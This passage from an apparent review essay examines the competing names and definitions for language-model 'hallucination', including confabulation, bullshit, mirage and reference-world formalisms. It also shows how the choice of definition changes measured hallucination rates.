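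In Claude 3.5 Haiku, known-answer features apparently influenced whether the model answered, since Lindsey and colleagues could make it answer or decline by strengthening or suppressing them. However, a familiar name alone could activate some of these features. Recognizing a name is a poor way to track truth, but a model that relies on it is hardly indifferent to whether an answer is available. Many small models, by contrast, report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right, as a bullshitter might.

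Training after the first stage weakens the second step. Developers can penalize wrong answers and reward a model for declining to answer, and models with nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA differ greatly in how often they decline. Fisher's position fits this difference better than the general claim that language models are indifferent to truth, which is most plausible for a model that has only learned to imitate text.

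Other critics object to "bullshit" as a moral term. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* questions whether Frankfurt's partly moral concept can apply to a system that is not an agent. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for memorable names for specific faults instead of "blanket moral judgements". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit".

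### Fabrication, mirage and undesirable output

*AI Hallucinations* favours "fact fabrication", meaning inaccurate information that a model invents, that is absent from its training data and that it presents lucidly. The term describes the output without referring to perception or illness. The paper also considers it free of the negative connotations of "hallucination", which is surprising because fabricating data is scientific fraud. *Confabulation* describes the opposite view, that "confabulation" has the advantage of not suggesting malicious fabrication.

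"Fabrication" is also too narrow a name for hallucination in general. It fits an invented court case, but a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from its training text has not fabricated anything. Neither has a legal tool that cites the real decision in *Robers* for the opposite of what the court decided.

Mills and Angell propose the term "AI mirage". In an episode of a podcast by information labs, they explain why they chose it from more than 80 alternatives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the term as a way to move attention from a supposed delusion inside the system to a misleading appearance that users experience. A mirage is a real optical effect that misleads travellers about what lies ahead.

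"Mirage" is probably the best of the metaphors for a chatbot, where harm usually comes from a reader believing the answer. It is less suitable for agents. When the agent in the simulated company sent Mark's password to Mike, the error had consequences before anyone had read anything misleading. Asadi and colleagues also already use "mirage" for descriptions of missing images, which they contrast with hallucinations.

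Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want to avoid metaphor altogether. They object to "reasoning" and "hallucinating", but also to statements that a system makes mistakes or makes up facts. Smith and colleagues, while arguing against "hallucination", write that the model "is making things up". Bender and Inie cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to show that it implements some part of understanding.

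Bender and Inie, who wrote about vocabulary again in June 2026 in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, have proposed replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output". The phrase attributes nothing to the system and reminds readers that people judge output by their own purposes. But it is far too broad, since insults, insecure program code and accurate instructions for making a poison are all undesirable without being false. It can also exclude falsehoods, because a user may want a flattering one. For most of what researchers measure, "false" or "unsupported" would be as neutral and more exact.

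### Four complaints and what a new name would cure

Critics of the word "hallucination" say that it attributes a mind to software, excuses the companies that make the software, stigmatizes patients and groups different errors together. These complaints are easy to confuse, but a replacement word can address one without addressing the others.

| Replacement | Attributes a mind | Excuses the maker | Stigmatizes patients | Lumps errors together |
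|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Bullshit | Remains, unless it refers only to design | Partly cured | Cured | Worse, as it includes true answers |
| Fabrication | Partly cured | Remains | Cured | Partly cured |
| Mirage | Cured | Remains | Cured | Remains |
| Undesirable output | Cured | Remains | Cured | Worse, as it includes other faults |

The complaint that "hallucination" implies a mind comes from the gap between the word's technical and ordinary meanings. Rohrbach and colleagues count a hallucinated object when a caption mentions something missing from a list of objects in the image, without claiming that the system experiences anything. A newspaper reader is unlikely to know that definition. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a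 broader human one. They call this ambiguity "strategic", which suggests that it is useful to speakers, who can benefit from the impression of a mind and fall back on the technical meaning when challenged. Replacing "hallucination" would help a little, but "reasoning" and "agent" would still create the same impression.

One objection to the word is that it excuses companies, because a hallucination is something that happens to a patient through nobody's fault. An article in The Wire argues that false answers, such as ChatGPT's claim that Mars has a population of 2.5 billion, result directly from design decisions. Bender and Inie add that the chat interface and the use of "I" are also design choices, and that treating a system as an agent in its own right hides the people who build and use it.

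A new name does little about this. "Mirage" may even make it worse, because a mirage has no maker and the word implies that the person fooled could have known better. "Bullshit" sounds more like an accusation, but writers usually direct it at ChatGPT rather than OpenAI. A writer who wants to assign responsibility has to name the company and the decision. Courts can assign responsibility whichever term is used. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages after its chatbot misstated the rules for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

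The complaint about stigma is the easiest to resolve, since any word from outside medicine would do. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, propose "AI misinformation" for this reason. They worry about stigma against both people who hallucinate and AI systems, although the second concern is hard to reconcile with the view that the systems have no minds. Thornton, a psychiatrist, also raised the use of the word in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in response to an article by the internist Teva Brender, as AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?* reports. "Confabulation" would not solve the problem, because it would associate false answers with people who have dementia or a brain injury, who have as much reason to object. Surveys, rather than arguments about meaning, are needed to find out how much either word affects attitudes to patients.

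No single replacement resolves the last complaint, because the problem is using one name for several errors. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) therefore recommends several terms from psychology, matched to particular examples. Using several terms is the right approach, though they need not come from psychology. "Extrinsic", "detached" and "misgrounded" already distinguish errors that need different checks, and they would do so just as well if "mirage" replaced "hallucination" as the general word.

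### The case for keeping the word

The main defence of "hallucination" is that people already know the word. The Cambridge Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2023, as *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* mentions, and Smith and colleagues list being widely understood as one of its advantages. Research on translation, captions, summaries and chatbots also shares the term, so a researcher who searched only for "confabulation" would miss most of that work and find several papers in which that word has opposite meanings.

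The clinical meaning of "hallucination" does not settle the dispute over its use in AI either, because psychiatrists also borrowed the word. *Neuropsychiatric symptoms in brain diseases* traces it to a Latin verb for deceiving or going astray, which Cicero used long before Esquirol gave it a medical definition. The word has therefore changed meaning in a new field before, though that does not show that the AI sense is harmless.

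*New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on misinformation, gives a more substantial reason for a separate term. It opens with a Google search summary that in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. It argues that such errors are a distinct kind of misinformation because they come from a system with no understanding of accuracy and no intent to deceive. The term "AI misinformation" would partly blur that distinction, since it also suggests false stories that people write with the help of AI.

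The word's familiarity is only a limited defence of it, because people can know a word without agreeing on what it covers. *AI Hallucinations* found no consistent definition, and *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes the existing ones as sometimes contradictory. The older, favourable sense is also still in use. Protein designers in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington use "hallucination" for a method of creating new molecules, although the Nobel committee that honoured Baker in 2024 wrote of "imaginative protein creation" instead.

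These limits are a reason to state the definition in use, whichever name a writer uses. A plainer description, where one exists, usually works better than any of the rival names. Charlotin's database of court decisions has "hallucination" in its title, but its entries distinguish fabricated cases, misrepresented cases and false quotations. A judge can act on those descriptions without deciding whether software perceives, remembers or cares about anything.

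## Where the definitions agree and where they conflict

Papers on hallucination often leave their definition unclear. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* examines 91 papers on text systems from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35 percent define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and the rest define it differently or not at all. Only 23 percent treat detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said researchers should separate the two tasks, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

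The paper also cites an audit by Venkit and colleagues (2024), which found that the share of papers that explicitly define hallucination has fallen steadily since 2021. Authors may assume that everybody already knows the word. But people given the same definition still disagree about whether particular outputs are hallucinations.

### One question and five annotators

In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe SHROOM, a competition for programs that detect hallucinations. They collected 4,000 outputs from systems that translate sentences, paraphrase them or write dictionary-style definitions of words. Five paid annotators, all fluent in English, judged each output by answering the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?"

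The annotators answered the same yes-or-no question using the same reference, but they split three to two on about 30 percent of the outputs. One disagreement was about whether a cigarette has to contain tobacco. The splits do not seem to come from carelessness, since Mickus and colleagues reviewed 200 answers from ten annotators, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a reason for every answer.

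Chance explains some of the three-to-two splits. If 80 percent of all people would give the same answer about an output, a panel of five would split three to two about 26 percent of the time. Mickus and colleagues accept that larger panels might show more agreement.

The best programs in the competition's two parts misclassified 15 and 19 percent of the outputs, measured against the majority answer. A program that judged every clear case correctly and guessed on the other 30 percent would also be wrong about 15 percent of the time. To do better, it would have to predict which answer three out of five annotators chose in the unclear cases.

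Mickus and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if it is fluent but does not follow from its reference. "My tie is blue" is not a hallucination if the reference is "my tie is the color of the sky". One system's paraphrase of "I am not sure where my phone is" as "How can I find the location of any Android mobile" is a hallucination, because the speaker never mentioned Android. Mickus and colleagues chose this test partly because detachment, the criterion from translation research, covers only the most extreme cases. They also object to counting repetition as hallucination, since it adds no new content.

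They compare their approach with that of *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024), which also uses logical consequence but includes information that the output leaves out. This requires checking both whether the output follows from the source and whether the source follows from the output. If the source is "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday", the output "Michael went to the bookstore" omits something, because it follows from the source but the source does not follow from it. The output "Michael happily went to the bookstore on Thursday" adds something, because the source follows from it but it does not follow from the source. With "Michael went to the bookstore on Friday", neither follows from the other. A wrong detail is therefore both an addition and an omission, and a researcher who excludes omissions has to decide how to treat it.

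### Four general schemes

Ji and colleagues call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if it adds to it, but these terms are awkward to apply when there is no source text. In one of their examples, a user types "dow jones industrial average please?" and the system calls the Dow an index of 30 major stock indexes, when it tracks 30 companies. They class the error as intrinsic although it contradicts nothing the user wrote, so they are treating world knowledge as the source.

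Later surveys gave such errors their own category. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Huang and colleagues (2023) that divides hallucinations into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations contradict or fabricate facts, while faithfulness hallucinations are inconsistent with the instruction, the context or the model's own logic. The Dow error would be a factuality hallucination.

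Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, use three categories. (This is a different team from the one that made *MIRAGE-Bench*.)

- Input-conflicting: the output departs from what the user supplied. Asked to summarize a text about a friend called Hill, a model calls him Lucas.
- Context-conflicting: the output contradicts something the model wrote earlier. A model names Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and a few sentences later calls him Stern, the name of a former commissioner.
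- Fact-conflicting: the output contradicts world knowledge. A model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

They use "conflicting" more broadly than its ordinary meaning. They gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the text did not mention, and they class this as input-conflicting. They also treat every unverifiable statement about the world as fact-conflicting, because they want a clear standard that evaluators can apply. They acknowledge that this includes a model's idea for a new research paper, which may be good but which nobody can verify yet.

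The schemes so far mostly cover the same errors under different names. The Dow answer, for example, is a hallucination in all three. Bang and colleagues, however, classify errors differently because they separate hallucination from factual error altogether. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data.

They explain this with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. In one example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. This answer is false after the Paris Games of 2024, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another, a document in the prompt places the latest Games in Cape Town, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which they count as a hallucination because it contradicts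 the document, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

HalluLens keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from the survey by Ji and colleagues but changes what they mean, although Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung worked on both papers. In HalluLens, an intrinsic hallucination is anything that the input contradicts or does not support, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. When a summary of an article about a ferry to the port of Calais adds the word "French", the addition is extrinsic under the survey's definition but intrinsic under the new one. The Dow error changes from intrinsic to extrinsic if the training data describe the index correctly. A reader who learns that most of a model's errors were "extrinsic" needs to know which paper the evaluator followed.

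Bang and colleagues argue that the two problems need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when uncertain avoids hallucinating but learns no new facts, while a model that can look things up gains facts. They also point out that people may dispute the facts, whereas the training data are fixed.

Few people outside the company that trained a model can inspect its training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that developers trained most advanced models on it. To test how models handle gaps in the training data, they ask about things that do not exist. In practice, their short-answer test compares a model's answers with an encyclopedia, as a test of factuality would. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that SimpleQA and similar collections fit the scheme poorly, because researchers usually haven't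 confirmed that the training data contain the answers.

Bang and colleagues also do not count a false statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. If a model trained on conspiracy websites answers that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, it has not hallucinated in their sense, although Ravichander and colleagues use this case as an example of a hallucination. The distinction may help a developer decide whether to fix the data or the model, but it does not help a user who receives the false answer.

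### One definition with adjustable parts

Liu and colleagues argue that the older definitions share one structure and differ only in how they fill it in. An evaluator has to specify:

1. a reference world *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*), where *S* contains the possible states of the world, *H* the possible histories of the interaction, such as instructions and earlier messages, and *R* the rules for which combinations are allowed;
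2. a view *V*(*W*, *x*), the part of that world that the model can see when it receives input *x*;
3. a conflict policy *P*, which settles which source prevails when two disagree;
4. a way of extracting the set of claims *C*(*y*) from an output *y*.

Given *W* and *P*, the output *y* contains a hallucination if the truth function *T*(*x*, *c*) returns false, rather than true or unknown, for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*).

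In one worked example, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model also receives an encyclopedia entry describing Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Under the policy that retrieved documents override everything else, both claims about Freedstadt are false, so the answer is a hallucination.

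Liu and colleagues label the population claim "unknown" because the entry gives no population. If the model had replied only that Freedonia has two million people, the reply would not be a hallucination under their definition, because it would contain no claim labeled "false". The model would still have invented the number, just as it invented the capital. Zhang and colleagues would count the reply as a hallucination because they include unverifiable statements.

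For Liu and colleagues, the view, meaning what the model has access to, helps explain an error but doesn't affect whether it counts as a hallucination. When the model named Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate, it had no access to the prize records, but they still count the answer as a hallucination. For Bang and colleagues, whether an output is a hallucination depends on what the model had access to. To reproduce their definition, an evaluator has to make the training data the reference world. The policy must then label a claim true if any document supports it, so the claims that Obama was born in Hawaii and that he was born in Kenya would both be true. The formula permits this, but a set of contradictory claims hardly describes a world.

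The framework works best where a reference can go out of date. For open questions, Liu and colleagues recommend a limited, dated reference, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day, so that the choice of copy determines the right answer in advance. If the question is where the most recent Summer Olympics were held, "Tokyo" is right according to a copy from September 2023 but wrong according to one from September 2024.

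### Older definitions that fit badly

Maynez and colleagues count every addition that the article doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true. The definition from Liu and colleagues gives the same result only if the evaluator treats the article as complete, so that anything it doesn't mention counts as false. Because this assumption determines whether such additions count as hallucinations, an evaluator should state it as openly as the conflict policy.

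Translations with a wrong name are harder to fit into the formula. If the source names Michael and the translation names Jerry, the translation makes one false claim, which is enough for the formula to count it as a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues deliberately exclude wrong names because their criterion is detachment, or how far the whole translation departs from the source. No choice of reference or policy can reproduce that criterion. If an evaluator extracted and judged only one coarse claim from each translation, such as "this is what the source is about", the extraction step would already be applying the detachment criterion, and the formula would add nothing.

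The formula also covers only output that makes a claim, so it excludes much repetition, as well as nonsense, which Ji and colleagues include. A translation that gives one correct phrase five times may contain no false claim, but translation researchers could count it as an oscillatory hallucination.

The reference-world definition can cover self-contradiction only if it also counts some corrections as hallucinations. If a model's story gives a character blue eyes on one page and brown eyes on the next, no outside fact makes either claim false. The evaluator can treat the earlier text as authoritative, since the reference world includes the history of the interaction. But under that policy, a model that first names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then corrects itself to Canberra hallucinates when it makes the correction. Zhang and colleagues' wording has the same problem, because the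 correction conflicts with what the model wrote before.

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how much an error matters. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a program that summarizes a conversation between a doctor and a patient. A false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while a false statement that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Each summary contains one false claim, so a yes-or-no verdict treats them alike. An evaluator can rate severity separately, but a hallucination rate alone would not show the difference.

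The formula's most serious difficulty is with confident guessing, which Liu and colleagues do not want to call hallucination. Suppose two models both answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney. One has learned this as a fact, while the other is uncertain between Sydney and Canberra and guesses because training rewarded guesses. Both make the same false claim, and the formula classifies them the same way.

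An evaluator could not separate the two from these answers alone, and would need further evidence such as the probabilities behind each answer, repeated samples or the effect of a penalty for wrong answers. The paper is also inconsistent here, since it later says a model with an excellent internal picture could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements". The formula is worth keeping without the exclusion, because evaluators can then apply it to the material they have and investigate the cause of an error separately.

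### Four outputs under six definitions

The table applies six definitions to four outputs:

- a summary that adds "French" to the article about the port of Calais;
- the translation "Jerry went to the bookstore on Thursday" for a sentence about Michael;
- a caption that mentions a bench when the picture has none;
- the answer "I'm not sure, but I think Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022", when he won it in 2023.

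The row for task researchers uses each task's definition from earlier work, by Maynez, Guerreiro, Rohrbach and Wei and their colleagues respectively. Several of the other definitions were written for text, so their results for the caption depend on counting the picture as the input.

| Definition | True addition | Wrong name | Absent object | Hedged wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task researchers | Yes: the article does not support it | No: the translation is still about the source | Yes: the picture has no bench | Yes, as a wrong answer: the hedge is ignored |
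| Ji and colleagues | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | Probably: it contradicts world knowledge |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes: the input does not contain it | Yes: it conflicts with the input | Yes: it conflicts with the input | Probably: it conflicts with the facts |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes, intrinsic: the input does not support it | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Only if the training data do not support 2022 |
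| Liu and colleagues | Only if silence counts as falsehood | Yes: one claim is false | Yes: one claim is false | No verdict: the claim is too vague to test |
| *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* | No, if "incorrect" means untrue | Yes: wrong and confident | Yes: wrong and confident | No: the answer expresses doubt |

The six definitions agree only on the bench example, in which a caption mentions a bench that is not in the picture. An evaluator can check the picture, see no bench and call the caption false. But if a summary says Calais is in France and the article never mentions France, the article does not contradict the summary. The evaluator needs an additional rule to count the unsupported detail as an error.

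The definitions also largely agree that omissions, which the table leaves out, are not hallucinations. A caption that fails to mention the woman's phone is not a hallucination under any of the six. Zhang and colleagues have a separate category, incompleteness, for answers such as instructions for changing a tyre that stop after two of the four promised steps. The Google team that studied translation in 2018 was an exception, since it counted outputs that skipped to the end of the sentence as hallucinations.

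The definitions differ most on the hedged date. Ji and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give no rule for hedges, so their verdicts are inferred from how they treat wrong answers in general. Liu and colleagues would judge "it is 70 percent likely that Fosse won in 2022", which can be tested, but they place a vague "likely" outside their framework. Yona and colleagues would first check whether the model was actually uncertain.

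The formal test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* does not always match the paper's own definition. The researchers ask the model the same question in different words and under different settings, then label the question rather than the single answer. If any version produces the right answer, they count the original error as a type of hallucination they call a semantic illusion. The hedged answer about Fosse would therefore be a hallucination if one rewording led the model to say 2023.

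The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model first states without hedging that Fosse won in 2022, never gives the right year, and answers one rewording by saying it does not know. The formal test labels the question as expressed uncertainty, so the false answer does not count as a hallucination. One set of test conditions instructs the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, which makes this outcome more likely. The researchers present their labels as diagnostic and dependent on the conditions tested, but a reader who knew only the phrase "confident incorrectness" would expect the opposite label in both cases.

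These differences affect published rates. If a test set contained the four outputs in equal numbers, the hallucination rate would be 100 percent by Ji and colleagues' definition, assuming the hedged date counts, 75 percent by the task researchers' definition, and 50 percent by the confident-error definition. By Liu and colleagues' definition, it would also be 50 percent, or 75 percent if a claim the article doesn't mention counted as false.

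Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". With this test set, a developer could lower the hallucination rate under Ji and colleagues' definition by a quarter by removing the true additions, without changing the number of confident errors. If a model stated wrong dates without hedging, teaching it to hedge them would lower the confident-error rate but leave the SimpleQA grades the same. Neither change would remove Jerry from the translation.
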